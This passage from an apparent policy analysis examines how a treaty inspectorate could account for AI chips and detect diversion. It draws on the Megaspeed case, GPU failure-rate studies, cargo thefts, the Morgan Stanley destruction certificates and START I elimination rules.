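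According to customs records from the two countries, Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its launch in 2023 and November 2025. More than half were Blackwells, Nvidia's newest line at the time. Crypto News Navigator reports that Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells when they visited Megaspeed's data centers.

| Term in the balance | Blackwell chips |
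|---|---|
| Opening stock in 2023 | 0 |
| Arrivals by November 2025 | more than 68,000 |
| Transfers, failures, losses, eliminations | no published figures |
| Chips found in data centers | a few thousand |
| Inventory difference | more than 60,000 |

The last figure is probably too high, because the arrivals and the count may not refer to the same date. Malaysian trade records show that at least 17,544 of the chips, a Blackwell model called the GB300, arrived in November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia's staff may have visited before then. Excluding those chips still leaves a difference of roughly 45,000, or over 90,000 H100-equivalents, since a Blackwell does more than twice the arithmetic of an H100. Nuclear plants avoid this problem by shutting down for stocktaking, so that nothing moves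 during the count.

The number of chips arriving was uncertain too. Nvidia gave American officials a count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through Nvidia's hardware partners, but Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 too low. Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through distributors and other intermediaries, according to Tom's Hardware. So Nvidia's records did not reliably show how many chips Megaspeed had, and reporters had to get the number from customs.

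In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. The next month it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips it found. Stanciuc also reports that Nvidia had told Washington it had visited eight data center operators, and that two said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on that.

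Nvidia also says it banned sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, five months before the GB300s arrived. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained the ban in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. According to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026), he said that Nvidia's teams had visited Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia and found no evidence of diversion. However, some equipment was still in boxes awaiting installation, and Nvidia's lawyer halted shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of the boxes.

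Megaspeed says it takes export controls seriously and has cooperated with American inspections. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its chips, as Cheong (2026) reported in *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*.

The matter is still open. On 16 November 2026 the American Commerce and Justice departments confirmed that they were investigating Megaspeed. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports that Commerce began its inquiry in 2024, federal agents made an on-site check in June 2025, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore said at the end of October 2026 that its investigations were continuing. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that chips supplied to Megaspeed had turned up in Shanghai. Huang replied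 in written testimony that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. But *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he told the committee's chairman he believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips.

None of this proves diversion, and it would not be diversion in the treaty sense anyway, since the chips were on no treaty inventory. Chips still boxed in a warehouse could explain the whole gap. But the case is a useful test of the claim that chips are easy to account for. The gap was enormous and the chips had serial numbers, yet a year later the public still doesn't know where they are. The cause was missing information rather than scanning errors. Nobody had a complete list of arrivals, nobody published any removals, and the customer could keep some of the boxes shut.

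An inspectorate with the factory's list of serial numbers and the right to open boxes could probably have settled the question in weeks. Megaspeed's own inventory will be weaker evidence, because the company is paying for it and because it comes so late. A chip that is in Malaysia in December 2026 may not have been there in November 2025. The inventory would be stronger evidence if the law firm published the serial numbers, so that others could compare them with the factory's and check for the same chips elsewhere.

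### What would be a significant quantity of chips?

Megaspeed's gap was large by any standard, but the parties to a treaty would also have to decide whether a gap of 50 chips, or 5,000, should raise an alarm. For plutonium, the IAEA bases its "significant quantity" on the amount a state might need for one bomb. Chips have no such natural unit, because the amount of computing a state can do depends on time as well as the number of chips. A state with half the plutonium it needs can't make a bomb by waiting longer, but a state with half as many chips can do roughly the same training run in twice the time. A significant quantity of chips therefore has to specify a period of time as well as a number.

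Baker assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. He compares this with Google's language model PaLM, which used about 6,000 chips for two months. That is 1,000 chip-years, a tenth of his lower figure. Baker and colleagues later chose a smaller scale, "thousands of AI chips for multiple months", to cover the most advanced models and their mass deployment without intruding on smaller projects. The draft by Scher and colleagues would register clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, which shows how small a cluster they think is worth tracking, but nobody has proposed that number as the loss that inspectors must be able to detect.

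Converting these figures into training operations makes them comparable. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations per second at its peak. In real training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and 40% of the peak is a reasonable assumption. A year has about 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds. For 10,000 H100-equivalents, that gives

10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations per year

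Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to outside estimates, so 10,000 missing H100s could complete about six training runs of that size in a year.

| Source of the figure | Chips and duration | Training operations |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, registration limit | 16 for a year | 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Baker and colleagues, taken as 3,000 chips for 3 months | 750 chip-years | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
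| Baker, lower figure | 10,000 for a year | 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Baker, upper figure | 100,000 for a year | 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

The table treats every chip as an H100. Scher and colleagues' own estimate for 16 H100s is about two and a half times higher, because they assume better efficiency.

The largest figure is more than 6,000 times the smallest, mostly because the proposals are trying to prevent different things. A treaty could avoid picking a number out of the air by working backwards from its own training limit:

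significant quantity = prohibited operations ÷ operations per chip in the time available

One H100-equivalent performs about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations in a year at 40% utilization. If the treaty prohibits training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and inspectors want to detect any loss of chips large enough to complete such a run within a year, the significant quantity is about 8,000 H100-equivalents, close to Baker's lower figure. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which lowers the significant quantity to about 80 on the same assumptions. A detection threshold of 10,000 chips would be more than a hundred times too high to enforce that limit.

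The smaller the significant quantity, the more chips inspectors have to examine. Baker calculates that to have a 90% chance of detecting a violation in a world with 2.5 billion chips, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 chips a year if the violation involved 100,000 chips, and 580,000 if it involved 10,000. For a violation involving 80 chips, the same method gives about 72 million a year.

A large chip stock also makes it harder to rule out false removals, in which working chips are reported as failed. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025. A significant quantity of 10,000 is 0.06% of that, a similar proportion to 8 kg of plutonium in a plant that handles 8 tonnes. Careful counting would easily show a gap of that size in the racks. But if inspectors were unsure of the failure rate by just a tenth of a percentage point, they would be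 unsure about 16,000 H100-equivalents, and the whole significant quantity could be hidden among the reported failures.

So even a small gap in the count can raise an alarm. At a site where scanning errors are about three chips, inspectors can reasonably query a shortfall of ten, whatever the significant quantity is. The significant quantity matters more for deciding how many chips to examine and how much unproven breakage, loss and theft the treaty can tolerate in total.

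### Why the number would age

An alarm threshold set as a fixed number of chips would go out of date within a few years. The IAEA could keep the same significant quantities for two decades because the physics of a bomb didn't change.

Counting the significant quantity in H100-equivalents accounts for faster chips but not for better algorithms, which let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Baker notes that a treaty's training threshold would ideally be updated as algorithms improve, so that it keeps covering high-risk development. The significant quantity would have to change with the threshold. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, a significant quantity of 10,000 H100-equivalents would shrink to 1,250 after three years.

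The total stock has also been growing, with new capacity doubling every nine months according to Bogaart and colleagues. If the stock itself grew at that rate, it would be 16 times larger after three years. Finding 1,250 missing H100-equivalents in it would then take about 128 times as much random checking as finding 10,000 today, assuming that chips stayed the same size. One practical argument for restricting chip production in a treaty is that it would slow this growth.

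Growth could also be a reason to raise the significant quantity. If states mainly fear that a rival will overtake them, the hidden cluster's importance depends on its size relative to the largest legal ones, so 10,000 H100-equivalents matter less every year. If they fear that anyone at all will build a particular dangerous system, the size of other clusters is irrelevant and the quantity should fall as algorithms improve. The second fear seems the better basis for a treaty that prohibits training above a fixed limit. Such a treaty would need a procedure for revising the quantity every year or so, although states usually take much longer to reach agreement.

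### How soon inspectors would need to know

The chip equivalent of the time needed to make a bomb, which the IAEA uses for nuclear material, is the time from removing the chips to finishing a prohibited training run. The IAEA usually assumes the worst. Doing the same here means assuming that the hidden building already has power, cooling and networking installed, and that training starts almost immediately.

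| Missing H100-equivalents | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

These times assume 40% utilization at every cluster size. Larger clusters are harder to keep busy, so a cheater using one would likely need more time than this.

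The draft by Scher and colleagues allows 90 days between register updates, in which time about 320 missing H100-equivalents could reach its limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A quarterly balance would therefore have to detect losses smaller than that. Even then, a thief with 10,000 chips would reach the limit long before the next update, and the accounts would not reveal the theft in time, though cameras and seals might. Quarterly accounts look much more useful with a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, because a thief would need more than 32,000 H100-equivalents to reach it between updates.

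Late detection is a problem because inspectors who recover the chips after training ends can't be sure of recovering every copy of the model. The inspectorate also needs time to investigate, and other states need time to respond, so the goal for detection time should be shorter than the training time, perhaps by several weeks.

Discovering a diversion late is still useful if the state wants the chips to run models as well as train them. A state that diverts 10,000 chips to run many AI agents benefits only while the chips are working, and loses any further benefit when inspectors find them.

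## Chips reported as broken

Every large data center loses chips to faults, so breakage is the most believable reason for removing a chip from the inventory. As the example of the 1,000 "broken" chips showed, the inventory difference stays at zero if a state records each diverted chip as failed. An inspector could catch this by asking to see the broken chip. But if the rules let operators scrap broken chips on their own, an honest operator wouldn't have the chip either, so its absence wouldn't prove diversion.

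A partly true report is harder to catch. A chip fails and the operator sends it for repair, but the repair works and nobody puts the chip back on the list. An inspector who looked into the original fault would find good evidence for it. To expose the diversion, inspectors would have to follow the chip until it returned to a declared rack or they took custody of it.

### When a fault justifies removing a chip

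Most faults don't destroy the chip. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) describes how Meta sorts hardware errors into transient ones and permanent ones, which require a vendor to repair or replace the hardware. Treaty accounting also needs to separate the permanent faults that can be repaired from those that can't.

A transient fault goes away after a restart. A cosmic ray, for example, can corrupt data in a GPU's memory and crash the job without damaging the chip. Recent Nvidia chips can also replace a faulty row of memory with a spare row at the next reset. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff handle faults at Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. They let the running jobs finish, reboot the server and test it. They return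 the server to service if it passes; otherwise it stays out of service until somebody replaces the GPU.

A repairable fault may be in a cable, a connector or another part of the machine. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's system for repairing both Nvidia H100 machines and its own TPUs. Each machine has more than 100 replaceable parts. Software identifies the part that is probably faulty, and a technician follows a fixed sequence of repairs. For a faulty CPU, the technician first reseats it (takes it out and plugs it back in), then replaces it, then replaces the motherboard, retesting the machine after each attempt. Reseating a part once fixes many failures.

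| State of the chip | Usual remedy | Entry in the treaty's books |
|---|---|---|
| Transient fault | Restart or reset | None |
| Repairable fault | Reseat, replace a part, or send to a repairer | Still listed, marked as under repair |
| Permanently dead | None | Removal, once inspectors have the chip |

Operators also retire chips that still work. A GPU that crashes once a week can repeatedly halt a training run on 16,000 chips, but it may be perfectly usable in a small cluster. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes 128 second-hand V100s, a much older Nvidia chip, that ran for a year after their new owners had sorted and stress-tested them. A chip written off honestly can therefore still provide useful computing power if nobody controls where it goes next.

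### How many chips really die

The best-known figures date from 2024, when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. In 54 days the run had 419 unexpected interruptions. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory, which makes 220. At the same pace for a full year, that gives

220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9%

*Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted*, an unsigned industry primer, uses roughly 9% as the share of data center GPUs that fail each year. This is too high for a rate of permanent failure because it counts interruptions, and a chip that stops a training run may work again after a restart or repair. One bad chip can also cause many interruptions before anyone removes it. At Delta, a single GPU produced 99% of the 38,905 errors of the most common type.

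The primer also cites an interview with an Nvidia employee, who estimated that the company can recover about 60% of returned units. If all 220 interruptions had led to returns, and 40% of the returned units had been unrecoverable, the permanent failure rate would have been about 3.6% a year. The true rate was probably lower, since many of those chips were presumably never returned. However, the recovery figure is weak evidence because it is one employee's estimate, reported in unsigned notes.

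Another unsigned document, *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, estimates that 2.5% to 6% of GPUs fail permanently each year, with a central estimate of 4%. Its low estimate assumes that most of Meta's "faulty GPU" interruptions were recoverable, so it relies partly on the Llama data and is not an independent measurement.

Studies that come closer to counting actual replacements suggest lower rates. Cui and colleagues analysed 855 days of logs from 848 of Delta's GPUs (A40s and A100s) and counted 63,253 errors. The serious memory faults that would normally lead to replacement affected at most ten GPUs, which staff "likely" replaced. That is about 0.5% a year, though it leaves out GPUs replaced for other reasons. *DumpsterCluster* reports 58 incidents in a year, of which eight were true hardware failures and only one was a dead GPU. One dead GPU out of 128 is 0.8%, but with so few chips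 the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to over 4%.

| Fleet | Events counted | Events per 100 GPUs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 run, 16,384 GPUs | Interruptions blamed on GPUs or their memory | 9 |
| Delta, 848 A40s and A100s | GPUs probably replaced after memory faults | up to 0.5 |
| Second-hand cluster, 128 V100s | GPUs replaced | 0.8 |

Reported failure rates depend heavily on what counts as a failure. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, with many cases needing repair by the vendor. That is 24% to 60% a year, which can't be the rate at which chips fail permanently. An operator could still cite the figure to justify a high number of write-offs.

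Error rates also change with each generation of chips. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) compared 448 A100s with 608 H100s at Delta, using 11.7 million GPU-hours of data. Uncorrectable memory errors were about three times as frequent per H100 as per A100, but the chips' recovery mechanisms handled 92% of them. Connections between GPUs regularly caused errors on the A100s but caused none on the H100s. An inspector who judged claims about broken H100s by experience with A100s would therefore expect too few memory errors and too many connection faults.

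Even less is known about how often new products fail. According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), the training-failure rate on Meta's new AMD chips more than halved from its peak as engineers fixed problems that had appeared only at scale. Wen and colleagues found that after six months of work on a new platform, engineers had seen only half as many distinct types of failure as on older ones. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) treat reliability as central to comparing H100s with Nvidia's newer Blackwell systems, but no operator appears to have published a count of Blackwell chips that failed permanently. The big cloud companies don't publish failure rates for the chips they design themselves, either.

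### Testing for too many failures

Suppose a state declares a million chips, and 2% of them die each year. Inspectors expect 20,000 failures. If chips fail independently of one another, the yearly count varies by roughly the square root of the expected number:

√20,000 ≈ 141

A state that reports 25,000 failures when 20,000 are expected is about 35 standard deviations (of 141 failures each) over the expected number. Chance would almost never produce such a large excess, so the report would stand out immediately. With the error rates that inspectors have used for plutonium (a 95% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm), they could detect as few as 3.29 × 141, or about 465, false failures.

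All of this assumes that inspectors know the true rate is 2%. Suppose instead that 2% is their best estimate, with a standard error of half a percentage point. Half a percentage point of a million chips is 5,000 chips. If N is the number of chips, p the expected failure rate and u the uncertainty in that rate, the total spread σ is given by

σ<sup>2</sup> = Np + (Nu)<sup>2</sup> = 141<sup>2</sup> + 5,000<sup>2</sup>

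so σ is about 5,002. The claim of 25,000 is now only one standard deviation above the expected count, and there is about a 16% chance that an honest state would report at least that many. The smallest number of false failures that inspectors could reliably detect jumps from 465 to about 16,500. If the treaty's significant quantity is 10,000 chips, a state that took all of them would still have about a 36% chance of not setting off the alarm.

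| Declared chips | Expected failures | Detectable false failures, rate known | Detectable false failures, rate uncertain by 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 47 | 170 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 147 | 1,650 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 465 | 16,500 |
| 10,000,000 | 200,000 | 1,470 | 164,500 |

In the third column, a fleet 100 times larger can hide only ten times as many chips, because chance variations in failures partly cancel out. In the last column, it can hide nearly 100 times as many, because uncertainty about the failure rate affects every chip in the same direction and so grows in proportion to the fleet. This uncertainty can't be averaged out with more data on reported failures. With these numbers, it is larger than the uncertainty from chance in any fleet of more than about 800 chips.

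Half a percentage point may be optimistic. Kokolis and colleagues studied two Meta clusters, one with about 16,000 A100s and one with about 8,000, over 11 months. Both had the same design, yet staff swapped GPUs about three times as often in the larger one, possibly because its workloads were more demanding. If a company can honestly report losing 1% of the chips in one cluster in a year and 3% in another of the same design, a state with a million chips could report anything from 10,000 to 30,000 failures and cite a precedent.

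The rate also varied within a single cluster. In the larger one, failures of all kinds ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 server-days. A driver bug raised the rate for a while, and later a few servers with bad network links did the same. The rate also tended to rise whenever staff added a new health check, because they could then see faults that had probably been there all along. Most of these failures were not dead chips, but they show how easily the reported rate can jump even when an operator is honest. They also suggest that failures come in bunches, as they would after a bad production batch or a cooling accident. If so, the figure of 141 is too low.

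A more basic weakness is that the test catches only states that report too many failures. If a state with a million chips cools them well and loses just 1% a year while inspectors expect 2%, it can report 20,000 failures, divert 10,000 working chips and still match the expected rate. If the inspectorate calculates that rate from states' own reports, a state that exaggerates its failures from the first year also raises the rate that inspectors later expect from it.

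Inspectors could avoid this problem by measuring the failure rate themselves. If they picked 2,200 of the million chips at random and witnessed every failure among them for a year, they would know the 2% rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. That's enough to detect roughly 10,000 false failures. To detect 1,000, they would have to watch about a quarter of the fleet, which would be more work than looking at all 20,000 dead chips.

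### Handing over the dead chips

The simplest remedy is to keep every broken chip on the declared inventory until inspectors have it. The draft by Scher and colleagues comes close to this rule, since it counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. Inspectors would no longer need to know the failure rate, because a state that wants to write off 5,000 extra chips would have to hand them over and couldn't use them in a hidden building.

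Each data center could put its broken chips in a sealed cage for inspectors to collect on regular visits. If a country had a million chips and 2% failed each year, about 55 would fail per day nationwide. Scher and Thiergart propose cameras to check that declared chips don't leave their data centers, and the same cameras could cover the cage.

Under a handover rule, inspectors wouldn't have to prove whether a chip was really broken, since a working chip in the inspectorate's cage is no threat to the treaty. This is a big practical advantage because some faults are very hard to reproduce. The problems Meta's engineers found on their AMD chips included silent data corruption, in which a chip gives wrong answers without reporting an error. Such a chip could easily pass a quick test, which would make its owner seem to be lying.

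They would, however, have to check that they had received the right chip. They couldn't identify a completely dead chip cryptographically, so they would depend on physical markings and on records made when the chip was new. They would also need to open some units to check that the processor and its memory were inside. If 5,000 of 25,000 returned boards were empty, opening 14 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one empty board. Boards that come back from repair also need checking, because the repairer may have sent a different unit. In that case, the register should link the old identifier to the new one and show where the old chip went.

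Manufacturers' warranty records provide a second source. *Reverse Supply Chains in Semiconductor / IC Industry*, from the same collection of unsigned notes as the primer, describes Nvidia support teams that examine failure reports and check whether the customer is entitled to a replacement. Nvidia sometimes ships the new unit first, and according to *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted*, the customer then typically has ten days to return the broken one. The manufacturer loses money if a customer keeps both, so it has a commercial reason to check failure claims, which a state-controlled data center lacks. If a state claims 25,000 failures but the manufacturer received only 12,000 returns, inspectors can ask about the other 13,000 chips.

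These records have gaps. Warranties expire, and Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's purchases was 50,000 chips too low. Google designs its own TPUs and runs them in its own data centers, so there is no separate seller whose records could be checked against Google's. Published financial accounts are even less useful. The primer puts Nvidia's warranty reserve for fiscal 2026 at about $2.81 billion, more than double the year before. But a reserve is money set aside for expected claims, and nobody outside the company can work out from it how many chips failed.

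Maintenance logs could support or undermine a claim that a particular chip has broken. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs, where each repair ticket names the GPU, the type of fault and the time. Hardware faults accounted for 41% of the tickets and software faults for 46%, so a ticket alone is poor evidence that a chip has died. Monitoring software also recorded temperature, power and memory errors every minute. In a test, the paper's system used these readings to predict 80% of overheating faults, typically about a day ahead.

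It caught only 42% of the cases in which a GPU failed to replace a faulty row of memory, so the lack of a warning sign doesn't prove that a failure report is false. The operator also controls the logs and could invent a fault afterwards. Logs would be much better evidence if the data center sent them to the inspectorate continuously, before anyone knew which chips it would report as broken.

Comparing failure rates across sites and states is the weakest of these checks, because the rates at Meta's two clusters differed threefold. It works better if inspectors compare chips of the same model and age doing similar work. Even then, an unusually high rate is mainly a reason to visit a site sooner and look more closely at its broken chips.

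### Cost, secrets and local repair

Operators would complain about the cost of handing over chips, and the complaint would be justified if they had to give up every faulty chip for good. If the 20,000 permanently dead chips are the 40% of returned units that nobody can recover, then operators returned 50,000 units in total, and 30,000 of those were repairable. Destroying those 30,000 would waste more than $900 million a year at the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100. The treaty therefore needs a repair route in which the chip goes to an approved repairer but stays on the list. Taking only the dead chips would cost operators little by comparison, because the remaining value of those chips is mostly scrap and spare parts. Manufacturers may want some of them back to find out why they failed, and inspectors could allow that if they recorded the transfer.

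A state might then claim instead that 5,000 working chips were "under repair" and leave them in that category for years. But those chips would still be on the declared inventory, so inspectors could pick some at random and ask to see them. A time limit on repairs would also help. Once it passed, the operator would have to return the chip to service or hand it over.

A more serious worry is the data left on the boards, because an operator can't run a normal erase procedure on a board that won't start. A GPU's main memory loses its data when the power goes off, but small storage chips on the board may keep firmware settings or security keys. The operator could remove or destroy those chips while an inspector watched, provided that the processor and its identifying marks survived. Or the inspectorate could keep the boards inside the country, in a store that neither side could open alone. Baker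 notes that in the nuclear case states accepted having inspectors and their equipment close to sensitive information, which is some reason for optimism, though the operator of a military data center might still refuse.

States would also want their own firms to do repairs. Some have good commercial reasons, and a state under export controls may be unable to send chips back to the manufacturer. A treaty that required all repairs to be done abroad would probably fail, and the requirement would be unnecessary. Most repairs of the kind that Wen and colleagues describe happen inside the data center, so the chip never leaves its declared location. For other repairs, the state could license a limited number of repair shops and declare them as sites with their own inventories. Each shop would have to account for every chip it received and send any it couldn't fix to the inspectorate, as with any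 other broken chip.

Repair shops would need closer monitoring than their size suggests. A technician can sometimes build one working board from the parts of two broken ones, and a broken board may carry several processors, only one of which has failed. If the register tracked boards, writing off one board could remove several working chips from tracking. The register should track each processor separately, even though that means more identifiers to check.

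A state that has to hand over every broken chip gains very little by inventing failures. It would do better to report its missing chips as stolen or burned, because it could then claim to have nothing to hand over.

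## Chips reported as lost, stolen or destroyed

A stolen chip leaves inspectors nothing to examine, whereas a destroyed one should leave debris.

START I, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range nuclear weapons, drew a similar distinction between disabled and lost missiles. Under its *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* (1991), the owner of a missile disabled beyond repair still had to destroy it under inspection. But if the owner judged that it had lost a missile in an accident, it only had to notify the other side, and the missile stopped counting toward the treaty's limits from the date in the notice. Taking the owner's word was tolerable for missiles because countries rarely lose them and one extra missile changes little, but chips go missing by the truckload.

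### Theft on the road

Thieves in the United States stole a lot of AI hardware in 2026, mostly in transit. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* (2026), which draws on an NBC investigation, puts losses since June at more than $100 million of computing and related equipment. In November, Californian authorities were investigating a hijacking of Nvidia chips that involved a disguised food delivery truck (Lilly, *Grand Theft Hardware As Thieves Steal $11.4M NVIDIA Chip Shipment*, 2026). The thieves' methods include hacking, phishing, ramming trucks and faking GPS signals. TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (2026) reports that they also stage collisions on the route from Silicon Valley to Southern California.

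The table converts the reported values into H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000. The results are rough because some of the stolen goods were other equipment and newer chips have different prices.

| Reported theft | Value | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| California shipment, reported in November 2026 | $11.4 million | 370 |
| Around the Mojave Desert, June 2026 | $13 million | 420 |
| One theft in Reno, 2026 | $38 million | 1,200 |
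| All thefts in transit, June to October 2026 | over $100 million | over 3,200 |

A state that falsely reported a stolen load of 400 chips could point to genuine thefts of about that size, but it would have more trouble explaining 10,000. Thefts since June amount to roughly 7,700 H100s a year. If the United States has 72% of the 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025, it is losing less than 0.07% of its chips to theft each year, or about 700 per million. Theft is therefore much rarer than breakage, and a state with a million chips that reported 10,000 stolen in a year would be claiming about 14 times the American rate.

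Smaller claims are harder to challenge because chips disappear in batches. Suppose a typical stolen load holds 1,000 chips. A state with a million chips should then expect 0.7 thefts a year. If thefts are independent, it has a 50% chance of at least one in a year, a 16% chance of at least two and a 3% chance of at least three. Inspectors who accept a 5% false alarm probability couldn't object until the third load, by which time 3,000 chips would be missing. That may be acceptable if the significant quantity is 10,000 H100-equivalents. But a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> training operations would imply a significant quantity of 80, and a single load is more than twelve times that.

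### What would make a claim of theft believable

An insurer facing a $38 million claim will want to know whether the chips were on the truck, but inspectors can't rely much on its findings if the state controls the insurer and the police. Evidence the inspectors gathered themselves before the reported loss is much better.

A police report can confirm that a truck disappeared without showing that it was carrying chips. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck that held only 20,000 pounds of sand. To establish what was in a truck, an inspector would need to scan the chips at the warehouse, watch the crew load them and seal the doors.

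The cameras and time limits that Baker proposes for transit would also help, since a late shipment would attract attention even if nobody reported a theft. A GPS tracker alone is weaker evidence, because thieves fake GPS signals and a state could do the same.

Inspectors could travel with large loads. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires 14 days' notice before any move, which gives inspectors time to arrange an escort. A state that replaces a fifth of its million chips each year receives 200,000 new ones, or 200 loads of 1,000. Escorting them all would be far less work than examining tens of thousands of chips, and it would also deter ordinary thieves.

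Stolen goods may resurface. Morales (2026), in *Cargo thieves target AI data center supplies in $1.3 million heists*, reports that authorities found $1 million worth of data center equipment and $300,000 worth of copper wire at a truck stop near Chicago. Morales notes that such specialised equipment is probably hard to sell. The inspectorate should therefore give the serial numbers of missing chips to manufacturers and repairers, who could report any that customers bring in. If none of the chips a state reported stolen turned up over several years, while other countries' did, that would be suspicious but not proof, since real thieves may have sold the chips to a buyer who never sends them for repair.

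A claim that chips were destroyed in a fire is easier to check than a claim that they were stolen. Silicon melts at about 1,414 °C, which is hotter than most building fires, so many of the processors should survive as recognisable pieces even if the boards around them burn. If a state claims that a fire destroyed 5,000 chips, inspectors can sift the debris and estimate how many were there. The state would have to keep the site untouched until they arrived. If a cargo ship sinks in deep water, inspectors may not be able to reach the wreck, and would then have to treat the chips on board as lost.

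### Morgan Stanley's certificates

Destroying chips leaves debris and a certificate, but the certificate may be worthless as evidence. In the best-documented example, Morgan Stanley's brokerage arm closed two data centers in 2016 and hired a moving company to clear out the equipment. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what followed in *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022).

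The moving company had no experience of destroying data. Under the contract, a specialist firm would wipe the devices and resell them, and the bank would receive inventories and certificates of destruction. The specialist kept a database that the bank could have checked at any time, but nobody at the bank did. The moving company soon dropped the specialist and sold equipment to a different firm, which resold it. In all, the moving company sold about 4,900 devices, some still holding customers' data.

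The new firm issued "certificates of indemnification", which stated only that it had taken possession of the goods and the risk of losing them. The moving company emailed these to the bank and called them certificates of destruction. According to the SEC, nobody at the bank read them, and the bank kept paying for data wiping although nobody was doing it. The bank found out in October 2017, when an IT consultant in Oklahoma wrote that he had bought some of its hard drives in an online auction and could read the data. Most of the drives are still missing.

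The bank also couldn't properly verify some destruction that had really happened. In 2017 the moving company certified the destruction of 61 servers containing 244 hard drives, but the serial numbers didn't match the bank's list because each drive had several and the two companies had written down different ones. By then the drives no longer existed, so nobody could check them against either list. The bank eventually resolved the matter using the manufacturers' records. The same problem could arise with a chip register, since a board, the processor on it and the server around it may each have a serial number. The treaty should specify which number counts, and inspectors should read it before the chip is destroyed.

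The SEC fined the bank $35 million, and the bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. Resource Recycling (2022), a trade publication, also reports an earlier $60 million fine from the Treasury and a $68.2 million settlement with customers that required the bank to hire an outside firm to look for the devices.

This was carelessness by a company that had good reason to want its old drives wiped. A state that wants to keep its chips would take more care with the certificates. So a certificate from the operator or its contractor shouldn't be enough to take a chip off the declared inventory.

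### Destruction in front of inspectors

START I shows how Baker's proposal for inspectors and cameras at the destruction of chips could work in practice. For missiles launched from vehicles, the START I protocol set out these steps:

1. The owner removed the warhead-carrying parts and, if it wished, the guidance electronics.
2. Inspectors confirmed the type and number of missiles and read each one's unique identifier.
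3. The owner burned or blew up any remaining solid fuel, then crushed, flattened, cut up or blew up the motor casings while inspectors watched.
4. The lead inspector and an escort from the host country confirmed the result in a written report.
5. The owner sent a notification, and the missile stopped counting.

Most of this would transfer easily to chips. The first step is a useful precedent for operators who worry about secrets, because it let the owner remove sensitive parts before the inspectors' check. But the destruction of missile silos was easier to verify than the destruction of chips would be, because satellites can't see whether a chip has been shredded. Owners could destroy a silo without inspectors present, provided the hole stayed visible to satellites for 90 days.

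Chips are also far more numerous. If 2% of a state's million chips failed each year, it would have about 1,700 to destroy each month, plus any it retired. Inspectors could watch the destruction in one monthly session at a central facility and keep the chips under seal until then. Cameras would mainly need to cover the store between sessions.

The rules might loosen with time. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) calls the elimination rules in New START, in force from 2011 to February 2026, "far less demanding" than those in the original START treaty. New START's monitoring was also cheaper and simpler. When it took effect, the two countries had many years' experience of inspecting each other. A chip inspectorate would have none, so it would make sense to begin with the stricter rules.

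### When is a chip destroyed?

A dead board may still carry a working processor. *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025), an investigation by the hardware review outlet Gamers Nexus, found independent repair shops in China that salvage valuable chips from the dead boards of export-restricted GPUs. Some of the rebuilt cards have more memory than Nvidia's official versions. One man told the reporters that detaching a GPU from its board and putting new solder contacts on it was no big deal. The reporters also spoke to a buyer in the United States who strips graphics cards and ships only the GPUs to China.

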